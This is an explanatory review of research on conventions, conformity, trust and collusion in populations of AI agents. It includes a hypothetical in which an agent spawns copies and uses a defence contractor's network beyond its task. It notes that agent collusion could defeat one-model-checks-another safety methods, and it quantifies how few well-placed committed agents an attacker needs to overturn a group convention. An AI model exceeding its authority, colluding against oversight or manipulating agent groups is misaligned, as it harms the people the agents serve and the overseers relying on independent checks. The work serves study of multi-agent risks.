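# What determines order, cooperation and conflict among AI agents living alongside humans

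## What order, cooperation and conflict mean among AI agents

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools and a goal, able to take many actions without a human approving each one. The model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. Other software, called the scaffolding, turns the model into an agent. The scaffolding shows the model its goal and the current state of the task, and the model writes a command, such as one to run a test or send a message. The scaffolding executes the command and shows the model the result, and the loop repeats. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that behaviour such as negotiation or deception rarely comes from the model alone, and arises once the model is given memory, planning and tools.

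AI agents now interact in shared codebases, markets and forums. According to *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, interactions between agents could plausibly outnumber those between people before anyone understands what makes the agents' interactions go well. An agent society, in a loose sense, is a population of agents that interact repeatedly and influence one another's behaviour. It has social order when its members can predict one another well enough to act without constant interference.

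What produces that order, and whether people gain or lose by it, remains unsettled. One answer is that it depends on how agents form beliefs, especially about each other. A belief here is whatever an agent's reasoning and choices show it takes to be true, whether or not the agent is conscious. In *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, Bülbül (2026) wants researchers to study the collective patterns that agents produce, but warns them against reading human qualities into the agents, since one may write "I trust you" without the words meaning what they mean between people.

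### How agents differ from people

People differ from one another, live for decades and remember who cheated them. None of this holds reliably for agents.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is easy to copy, so the cost of training one system can be spread over millions of running instances. Agents differ only in their model, scaffolding and context. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at once to build a game together, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name.

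Memory also works differently for an agent, which has only what fits in its context window (the text the model can read at one time) and what it or its scaffolding has saved in files. An agent that returns to a job the next day knows little about it beyond what is in its notes. Those notes can also be copied perfectly. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out that two copies of an agent can hold identical memories and give identical answers about who they are, while only one has the authority to continue as the original.

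Many agents exist only briefly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes software that starts agents for a single task, then clones or deletes them so quickly that lasting credentials become impractical. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2030, in which a householder lets a Claude agent speed up the home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a GPT service and a cluster of cheap Qwen agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The Qwen agents no longer exist, nobody claims the agent that approved the connection, and it is unclear whether the Claude agents were one actor or eighteen. Human cooperation depends heavily on people still being around later to be held responsible, and Anthropic notes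 that agents start out with no reputation to lose.

An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it works. Arbel and colleagues think the principal's instructions are only one source of the agent's goals. Training data, the rewards used in training, the deploying company's standing instructions and the environment also contribute, and these sources often conflict. Two agents therefore have "the same goal" only approximately, even if they are copies with the same prompt.

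### Four kinds of situation

Game theory describes such encounters with payoff tables. The tables below use invented numbers, and each cell lists the row agent's payoff first and the column agent's second.

Coordination means choosing actions that fit together when everyone wants a fit. Driving is the standard example.

| | Other drives left | Other drives right |
|---|---|---|
| Drives left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
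| Drives right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A convention is one of several equally good ways of acting that lasts because everyone expects everyone else to keep it. For example, two drivers do equally well if both keep left or both keep right, so an agent should drive left whenever it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. Hammond and colleagues showed that two conventions that each work on their own can clash. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2.

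Cooperation is harder. It means bearing a cost or a risk for a joint gain although each agent could do better alone by defecting. Suppose two agents rely on a shared set of software tests that somebody has to maintain:

| | Other maintains | Other shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Maintains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Shirks | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each agent does better by shirking whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both shirk and both end up with 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is a problem for any theory based on beliefs, because in a single round between unrelated agents, an accurate expectation about the other changes nothing. Expectations matter again if the two will meet later, and perhaps also if they are copies. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument favoured by some decision theorists, that an agent should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because the opponent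 will probably make the same choice, so the real options are 3 each or 2 each. But similar agents can still end up with the worse outcome. In a repeated version of the game that Anthropic ran, with communication allowed, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment.

Collusion is cooperation at the expense of people outside the group. Here two agents sell the same product, and the third number is what buyers gain:

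| | Other prices high | Other prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Prices high | 3, 3; buyers 4 | 0, 4; buyers 6 |
| Prices low | 4, 0; buyers 6 | 2, 2; buyers 6 |

The sellers' numbers are the same as those in the previous table. For the two agents involved, keeping prices high is the same achievement as maintaining the tests, and an agent that is good at one has much of what it needs for the other.

Conflict means that agents spend resources to thwart one another, leaving less to share than an agreement would have. Let two agents have claims on something worth 10:

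| | Other gives way | Other presses |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Presses | 8, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both press, they use up 8 of the 10 locking each other out. Even an 8–2 split would have left both better off. In this table, pressing is the better choice for an agent that thinks the other has more than a one in four chance of giving way. Two agents that each put that chance at 30 per cent will therefore fight, and both will have overestimated it.

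Order among agents can still be bad for people. Two sellers who keep prices high are predictable to each other, but buyers would be better off with a price war. The 8–2 split is also orderly, though the person whose agent got the smaller share may be unhappy with it. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe, such as having one model check another's work, depend on the models not cooperating with each other.

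### The general taxonomy of risks

Hammond and colleagues classify failures among groups of agents by what the agents want and whether people want them to work together. Agents miscoordinate when they have the same objective but cannot fit their actions together. They conflict when their objectives differ but overlap, and they miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. They collude when they cooperate where people wanted competition. The Singapore document adopts these three categories in its advice on managing agents. "Conflict" is broad enough here to include the two shirkers with 2 each. The narrower sense distinguishes a partner that does nothing from one that does damage, which probably call for different remedies.

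Testing agents one at a time will not catch these failures. Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* points out that a group of agents may not be safe even if each agent is. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that a group can lack a property that every member has, such as readiness to accept correction, and can have dangerous abilities that no member has.

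Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make failure more likely: private information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback, weak commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in groups, and new security holes. Only the first two are mainly about what agents know or hear. Even when two agents' beliefs are entirely accurate, a deal can fail because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later, which is called a commitment problem.

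### When a population counts as a society

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the Korean university KAIST, sets a stricter test than repeated interaction, with four requirements.

Agents have individualised objectives if each pursues its own or its user's interest even when this clashes with the other agents or with the system. The interests may be alike, as when every trader wants a profit. A coding team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer does not have individualised objectives, because the three agents do different jobs for a single purpose.

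Rules and governance are a shared structure that sets what agents may do, what they can see, how disputes are settled and the penalties for violations. Agents that deal with each other ad hoc across the open internet have no such structure.

Agents are autonomous only if they make most of the decisions themselves. Trading algorithms that execute a fixed strategy are not autonomous in this sense, and Lee and colleagues would say that their society consists of the firms that wrote them.

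The scale and complexity criterion requires a large population of agents with sustained dealings with one another. Two or three agents haggling over a price are too few. Chatbots that serve billions of users are numerous enough, but they don't meet the criterion if they never influence one another.

By this standard, Lee and colleagues argue, no AI agent society in the full sense exists yet. Moltbook, a social network for agents, has the scale, but outsiders have little means of telling an agent's own decision from its user's prompting. The list helps show what a given case lacks, but it is too strict for studying where order comes from, because it excludes populations without shared rules, which are where one would look to see whether rules can emerge. The looser sense of "society" includes them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how rules can emerge as agents watch others,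 imitate what succeeds, respond to approval and disapproval, and gradually converge on norms, meaning shared expectations about what agents ought to do.

### The claim and its rivals

Spelled out, the claim that order depends on belief formation has three premises:

1. Agents act on what they expect other agents to do.
2. They form those expectations mostly from what other agents have put in view, such as messages, code, prices and posts.
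3. So populations with the same goals can end in different orders, depending on how their members update their beliefs.

The payoff tables support the first premise for coordination and conflict, but show its limit in the one-round dilemma. Anthropic has a related view, suspecting that success at self-coordination has two components. The first is whether a model consistently considers how others see the situation and will react. The second is the judgement to stop and defer to a human, or otherwise settle the matter, when instructions are ambiguous.

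The second premise looks the most doubtful of the three. In its favour, *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose beliefs depend on one another and on the online text around them, so that errors spread when agents act on others' conclusions. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) goes further and holds that an AI system enters a social field through communication rather than through anything intrinsic to it. But the same essay grants that agents start with social ideas (veto, owner, authority) from the human text they trained on. And the 18 agents that picked one branch name had started simultaneously on the same model. A shared origin may explain some of what the premise attributes to observation.

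Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) provide some direct evidence for the third premise in *Flag Game*. They call the rapid formation and spread of beliefs a key driver of coordinated behaviour among agents, although they mean beliefs about the world, not specifically about other agents. In their game, each agent sees one small piece of a hidden national flag, swaps guesses with the others and tries to name the country. All the agents share this goal. In a version where everyone sees everyone's current guess, changing only the instructions on how to weigh those guesses raised the average share of agents ending on the right country from 0.54 to 0.81. When the agents talked in pairs, stronger encouragement to rely on peers helped up to a point and then amplified mistakes. Pavlova and Tanaka caution against applying results from a toy game to deployed swarms.

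Four other things might explain order equally well or better.

Goals are the most obvious factor, since the dilemma above depends only on them. Training shapes these goals. Anderson expects purely cooperative training to make agents defer to a group, which makes collusion more likely, and competitive training to make them exploitative.

Capability may also affect how well agents cooperate, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours building a fantasy game. Agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly touching one another's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor aligning each agent individually naturally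 leads to coordination.

Group performance also depends on the mix of models and the number of agents. The best flag-guessing teams combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which were about equally accurate alone but made different errors. In the pairwise game, accuracy peaked at 16 agents, and larger groups increasingly split into two camps, one of which was wrong.

Lee and colleagues favour institutions, lasting rules with some means of applying them, as the explanation. They treat safety as partly a property of the institutions that agents operate in. Among Anthropic's game builders, assigning roles or naming one agent chief executive made little difference. This is only weak evidence against the institutional view, because a title in a prompt comes with no means of enforcement.

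These explanations overlap. A penalty deters because agents expect it, so someone could redescribe every effect of an institution as an effect of belief. The claim that beliefs determine order, cooperation and conflict would then explain nothing, because it would fit any outcome. It has content only if different ways of forming beliefs lead to different results while goals, models and rules stay the same.

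A description of each case therefore has to state what the agents wanted, what they could see, how they formed beliefs, what rules applied, and what resulted. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets most of this in advance. Pavlova and Tanaka point out that in incidents outside the laboratory, nobody controlled what each agent saw and nobody can reproduce it afterwards, so how the agents formed beliefs is usually the hardest part to establish.

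## Experiments in which AI agents agree without being told to

Some laboratory experiments remove nearly everything that might make agents agree. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) started half of a group of agents on the letter k and half on the letter z, two meaningless options. They then picked an agent at random, showed it a list of what all the others supported, and asked which letter it wanted to support. They repeated this until each agent had chosen about ten times. The agents had no memory of earlier turns, nobody told them to agree, and they earned nothing by agreeing. The researchers also kept swapping the two letters at random so that a model's bias toward one letter could not create a majority.

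Groups of 50 agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs without being told to agree, while groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. The weaker models could still tell which side was ahead. GPT-3.5 Turbo had only a weak tendency to follow the majority, but it was right 95 per cent of the time when its whole task was to name the more frequent letter in a list of 51.

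### The majority force

A single number, m, describes the state of such a group: the lead of option A over option B as a share of the group. It is 0 when the group is evenly split, 1 when everyone supports A and −1 when everyone supports B. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses A roughly follows one formula:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force, which measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent picks each option with probability 0.5. Suppose 60 of 100 agents support A, so m = 0.2. An agent with β = 0.5 picks A with probability 0.55, and one with β = 2 picks it with probability 0.69.

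Whether a small lead grows or dies away depends on whether β is above 1. Count support for A as +1 and support for B as −1. An agent that has just chosen then has an average opinion of 2P − 1, which equals tanh(βm). As more agents choose, the group's lead drifts towards this value, and it comes to rest where

m* = tanh(βm*).

An even split, m* = 0, always satisfies this equation. When m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so new choices average about β times the current lead. A small lead therefore shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1. For example, a lead of 0.2 produces new choices that average 0.10 at β = 0.5 and 0.38 at β = 2. Physicists have long used this equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

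A growing lead does not always end in unanimity. At β = 2 it settles at about 0.96, with 98 per cent of agents on one side. That leaves about one dissenter at any time in a group of 50, which will soon have a moment with none, but about 21 in a group of 1,000, where the chance that all of them switch at once is negligible. The share of dissenters is roughly e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about one dissenter on average when β = (ln N)/2, which is about 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive this second threshold differently, by comparing the remaining distance to unanimity with the size of the random fluctuations. Above the threshold, the time to reach unanimity grows only with the logarithm of group size, but below it the time grows exponentially, so in practice a large group never becomes unanimous.

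For most of the models, β also fell as groups grew. It dropped below the rising threshold at a critical group size, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The researchers also started with a group of 150 Llama agents and split it each time it failed to agree. Over ten rounds, the agents separated into smaller groups that held together.

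All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, and the best current ones are far more capable. Critical size rose steeply with scores on standard tests of ability, but there were exceptions. GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 Turbo but had less than a tenth of its critical size. *Science Advances* published the final version of the study in August 2026. The accompanying press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compared the critical sizes with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can supposedly keep up relationships without rigid rules. That comparison is weak because, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, people coordinate through relationships, language, institutions and shared goals, while these agents only read a list of choices.

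The experiment is also poorly suited to testing the claim that order depends on belief. Every agent had complete and accurate information about all the others. The groups differed in how their members responded to that information, but they also ran on different models, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of belief formation from the effects of other differences between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku.

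A more common objection is that choices made without memory, stakes or a right answer reveal little about real societies. De Marzo concedes that the setup is minimal, but told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that this isolates conformity in its purest form and that adding goals or rewards should make coordination easier. Other experiments have added some of the missing features.

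### Conventions from memory and reward

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (published in *Science Advances* in 2025), gave agents both a memory and a reward for matching each other's choices. In their naming game, a typical population had 24 agents running the same model. Two randomly drawn agents at a time each picked a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's pick. If the names matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters, with both players' choices and the points. The agents did not know they belonged to a population, and nothing rewarded the population as a whole for agreeing.

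At first most pairs of agents chose different letters. Then one letter began to spread, and soon every agent used it. Three of the four models reached agreement by the fifteenth round, while Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters. Agreement emerged because agents tended to keep a letter that had matched and switch after a mismatch. In a version with two letters, agents running Llama 3.1 kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time after matching in their first encounter, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after failing to match.

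The result comes close to what the philosopher David Lewis meant by a convention. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis required that everyone expect the others to keep to the same option, out of several that would work, and prefer to keep to it as long as the others do. All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

In the naming game, agents use memory to form expectations about what others will choose, and they prefer to match because matching earns points. Any other letter would have worked as well. The agents lack common knowledge, because they don't know there is a population and so can't know what its members know. Agents in the k-and-z experiment are further from Lewis's idea of a convention. They conform to what the others do, but they have no reason to want a match. The naming game is therefore better evidence that expectations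 about others can sustain order.

Even so, agreement is not guaranteed. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a variant in which each agent keeps a list of words and decides whether to accept a word that another agent proposes. If it accepts, both agents drop all their other words. The researchers varied only the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. More randomness slowed agreement among agents running Llama 3.1 8B, because they often dropped their lists for words they had never seen. It sped up agreement among agents running Phi-3 14B. At the lowest temperature, 150 Phi-3 agents had more than 30 words each and still had not agreed after 175,000 steps, although the abstract reports that consensus is always reached. At the highest temperature, their lists shrank to about one word within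 10,000 steps.

### A group bias that single agents do not show

Some letters won the naming game far more often than others, although all the letters are equally good. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested whether individual agents already preferred those letters. When choosing between only Q and M, an agent running Llama 3.1 with an empty memory picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is no real preference. By their third encounter, agents were picking M 56 per cent of the time, and M tended to win from there.

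The bias comes from how the model responds to its history. Suppose an agent plays M while its partner plays Q, then plays Q while its partner plays M. After these two failures to match, it goes back to M 85 per cent of the time. With the reverse history, it goes back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. So the finding that single agents are unbiased holds only for agents with no history. A developer could find the asymmetry in a single agent by showing it invented histories, which ordinary bias tests do not do.

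In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded each model's word probabilities in every possible state of an agent's memory. An agent that remembers five encounters with two possible words can be in 1,365 such states. They then simulated populations from these probabilities, which takes far less computation than running the model at every step. They used pairs of words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his", and found that interaction could strengthen a preference, create one or reverse it. Single agents running Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

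The outcome was also more certain in larger groups. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in about 60 per cent of runs with 3 agents, 72 per cent with 10, 98 per cent with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. In a small group, whichever word gets ahead by luck tends to win. In a large group, the luck averages out and small asymmetries in the model determine the result. A developer who tests five agents and then deploys a thousand may therefore get a convention that rarely appeared in the tests.

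Who meets whom can also matter. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same records and placed up to 100,000 simulated agents on networks. When any GPT-4o agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in at least 95 per cent of runs. When each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. The model, payoffs and memory were the same in both cases, and the only difference was whose choices each agent saw. Such reversals are the sort of evidence needed to support the belief claim, but they were rare. Of 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 mostly settled on the same word on every network.

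### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

A population with a convention keeps it unless something disturbs it. Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always use the rival name. The whole population switches to that name if the number of committed agents exceeds a critical level, but below that level they only cause a few failed matches.

That critical number could be as low as 2 per cent for Llama 3 70B, which is a single agent in a population of 48, and as high as 67 per cent for Llama 2. It depended on the name as well as the model, since it takes more agents to overturn a name that the population would have favoured anyway. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the less favoured name abandoned it without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the figure was about 25 per cent.

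The position of the committed agents matters too. In the most unequal of the networks that Passaro and colleagues tested, the median share needed to overturn a convention was 35 per cent if the committed agents had the fewest connections, 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 3 per cent if they had the most. An attacker who knows which agents everyone else talks to would need about a sixth as many committed agents as one who places them at random. For most models, conventions were also easier to overturn on networks than in populations where everyone can meet everyone, so the earlier experiments probably overstated how secure a convention is.

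### Groups that settle on what their members disfavour

Letters and names have little at stake. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the list-of-choices experiment with 100 pairs of opinions, among them renewable energy against fossil fuels and cats against dogs. They also used nine mostly newer models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3. The earlier formula still fitted almost all cases once they added a term h for the model's own leaning:

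P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The leaning and the majority can now pull in opposite directions. Take β = 2 and h = 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent picks the option it leans towards with probability 0.69. If 95 per cent of the others support the opposite option (m = −0.9), that probability falls to about 0.06. The group then stays put for a very long time, with about 94 per cent of its members on the side they would otherwise not have chosen. Such a trap exists when β is above 1 and h, ignoring its sign, is smaller than

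√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2 the limit is about 0.27, and a group with a stronger leaning always finds its way back.

The simulations matched the formula's predictions. Fifty Gemma 3 agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification. When 90 per cent started on biological sex classification, almost every run ended there. On energy, the same model always settled on renewables, whatever the starting split. The starting split could trap agents in an opinion, as it did on gender, for about 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 30 per cent with GPT-5 mini.

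Somebody can also push a group into the trap. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones on the gender question and later removed them. The ordinary agents had switched sides and did not switch back, although none of them remembered the stubborn agents. Each saw only the current majority, which by then was made up of other agents that had switched. On the energy question, 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues warn that fewer than 10 per cent would be enough for some opinions, but 35 added to 50 is a much larger share.

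Results from these newer models also cast doubt on the critical group sizes. In groups of 20 to 500 agents running Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B or GPT-5 mini, β stayed level or rose slightly with group size, whereas it had fallen in most of the older models. This is not a strict replication, because the task involved political opinions rather than arbitrary letters, but it suggests that limits as low as 30 or 80 agents were specific to particular models from 2024.

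In AI safety, "misalignment" usually means that a system acts against human values or intentions. Flint and colleagues say that their own use of the term is internal to the game. A group of cat-leaning agents that settles on dogs would count as misaligned, though nobody is worse off. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that these experiments count an agent as aligned when it follows its own default position, and do not establish that the agents were aligned in any fuller sense before they interacted. The leaning is often mild, and the agents had to pick one of two labels, so "a position that each agent would reject alone" overstates what happened. The mechanism is still relevant to safety, because if a model leans only weakly towards the safe course of action, a visible majority for the unsafe one could be enough to keep a whole group on it. Tests of single agents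 would not reveal this.

### When there is a right answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length, after his assistants had all given the same wrong answer. Many people gave the same answer as the assistants. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) measured conformity in language models with text questions. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (2026), Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia adapted Asch's method for models that can read images. They showed a model an easy picture puzzle about lines, colours or dots, together with the wrong answers of up to ten supposed participants.

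The models solved the puzzles when working alone, but some gave the wrong answer almost every time after other participants had answered wrongly. Most of the models kept getting worse as the group grew, whereas people's error rate in such experiments levels off at 30 to 40 per cent once three or four others have answered wrongly. Conformity dropped sharply when a fifth of the participants gave the right answer, and almost vanished when the participants were evenly split. The models conformed more on harder puzzles, but their confidence in the right answer made no consistent difference.

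Most models conformed more when their answers were public than when they were private, and more when the prompt described the participants as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots. Some of this conformity could be sensible, because an agent that cannot trust its own eyesight does well to listen to ten others. But the difference between public and private answers is hard to explain if the models used the others' answers only as evidence of what was correct.

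Agents that publicly state views they don't privately hold give other agents a false picture of the group. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) measured this with eight models. The researchers gave agents a private opinion and let them talk in a group where 80 per cent privately opposed the view that seemed to prevail. The agents largely went along with that view. Telling them that others were supportive made almost no difference, and removing an instruction to fit in lowered conformity by only 14 percentage points on average. When asked privately afterwards how many opposed the view, the agents guessed 14 to 38 points too low, depending on the model. Here the order does rest on false beliefs about others, so an accurate count of private opinions might have ended it.

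### What is still missing

The effect persists when agents have memory, rewards or right answers, so the objection to the original experiment is much weaker. It still partly holds, because no agent in these experiments loses anything when the others get their way. De Marzo expected rewards to make coordination easier, which is plausible for rewards like those in the naming game, where both players want a match. That expectation does not extend to the shared tests that every agent would rather leave to somebody else.

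Sometimes agreement is a problem. The 18 agents that chose the same branch name in Anthropic's game-building test needed different names. De Marzo told Dolan that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself", and that it does not show whether agents can divide up work or reason about what others intend.

The models also had little chance to think, because in the 2026 opinion experiments De Marzo and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum, and the agents replied with only their choice. An agent that reasons before answering might notice that the majority has given no reasons, or it might equally conclude that so many others must know something. Agents that have to find a right answer together, as in the flag game, at least have a reason to ask whether the majority knows something.

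Most of this work also leaves out people, though they will share many of these groups. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied groups of people and AI agents that had to agree on a description. People were less willing to adopt wording they thought came from an AI, but more willing to adopt wording close to what the group was already using. As the share of agents rose, the second effect outweighed the first, so people adopted the agents' wording most readily in the groups with the most agents. People in those groups were also the least satisfied with the final description.

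## Experiments on whom AI agents believe

An agent choosing between two meaningless letters loses nothing by following the crowd, but when there is a fact to find, the crowd may be wrong and the agent has to decide whose reports to believe. Anthropic's August 2026 study tested this in two experiments. In one, an agent relied on several sources, one of which was lying. In the other, agents had to pool facts that only one of them knew.

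### One liar among four scouts

A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, such as how fast a route was. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would sooner or later contradict an honest report. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable.

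Anthropic compared the listener with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they contradict each other. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout as soon as its reports have contradicted those of two others. As the liar lied more often, listeners running Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent correct, while those running Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. Newer models generally closed more of the gap in accuracy between the two policies.

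This liar was fairly easy to catch because it never adapted. An agent that told the truth until a large decision came up would leave no earlier contradictions to find.

### Groups that ignore what only one member knows

The other experiment used a hidden profile, a kind of puzzle that the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts all four know favour the wrong option, but each agent also knows something the others don't, and these private facts together favour the right one.

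In groups running Mythos 5, a majority of agents chose the right option in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes. Groups running the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Flipping one coin for the whole group would have scored 50 per cent. These figures look more like one model far ahead of the rest than the rise in performance with model intelligence that Anthropic describes.

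Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested groups of agents in which each member had only some of the relevant facts. In one of their 65 tasks, agents choose where to evacuate. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they rule out the town across the bridge. Across 15 models, most of them from 2025, groups averaged 30.1 per cent correct, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent. People showed the same weakness to a lesser degree. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 39 per cent after discussion, and fully informed individuals scored 60 per cent. On the same tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored 23 per cent, and fully informed single agents scored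 73 per cent.

The agents could reason well enough once they had shared all the facts. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in its first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 4 to 93 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 98 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Other remedies were less effective. Instructing agents to share everything raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 47 per cent on three tasks. Appointing one dissenter doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 per cent. Discussion also helped larger groups less, adding 35 percentage points to accuracy in groups of three but less than one point in groups of seven.

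Groups of AI agents tend to stop looking for other answers once they agree. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave agents the starting answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. The agent groups became unanimous 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and whether they agreed was unrelated to whether they were right.

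A short procedure helped a great deal. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then it summed up the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80 per cent this way, and two Gemini models reached 73 and 74 per cent. The models, the goal and the scattered facts had not changed, so this is good evidence that how agents form beliefs can decide the outcome. It supports the institutional explanation just as well, because Li and colleagues changed a rule about how to talk.

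### Why a general dose of scepticism fails

In both experiments, one source disagrees with the rest. In one, that source is a scout who is wrong, and a listener that trusts every scout gets fooled. In the other, it is a colleague who is right and brings a decisive fact that nobody else has heard of. Making the listener less trusting would help it resist the scout but also make it dismiss the colleague, while making it more trusting would reduce the second error and increase the first.

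A lying scout contradicts others who reported on the same route, whereas a colleague with a private fact contradicts nobody's evidence, because the others never saw that fact. To use this difference, an agent has to keep track of who has seen what. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, which would be hard to explain if it were simply more trusting or less trusting than the other models.

Anthropic argues that institutions make human trust conditional in this way. People who manipulate others risk their reputations. Courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness, and peer review can set an author's claims against those of a dissenting reviewer. These institutions change the incentives around communication so that misplaced trust or distrust gets caught, but they don't make anyone a better judge of the truth. AI agents have no court to appeal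 to and no colleagues who remember them, though some people have proposed giving them lasting identities and reputations.

The argument is plausible, but institutions cannot be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 had none in these experiments and still did far better than the others on hidden profiles.

### What ten copies are worth

Agents often hear the same claim from several others, and how much that should count depends on where the others got it. If a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source that is right 70 per cent of the time says it is true, a Bayesian reasoner, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 0.7/0.3. The result is odds of 7 to 3, or a probability of 70 per cent. If a second, independent and equally accurate source agrees, the odds become (7/3)², which is a probability of 84.5 per cent. Ten such sources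 in agreement give odds of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

Now suppose the ten reports come from copies of one agent, which all read the same source and repeat it. The other nine reports add nothing, and the right answer is still 70 per cent.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no rule based only on the reports can be right both when they are independent and when one is a copy, because the reports are identical in either case. When two reports agree, the correct probability is 70 per cent if one is a copy and 84.5 per cent if they are independent, so any single answer is at least 7 percentage points off in one of the two cases. The reasoner therefore needs to know how the others formed their beliefs.

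Many real cases lie in between. Copies may read the same document slightly differently, and then a second reading helps a little. If the errors of any two reports have correlation ρ, then m reports are worth

m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

independent ones. The formula is exact for equally correlated, normally distributed errors. It gives m when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1.

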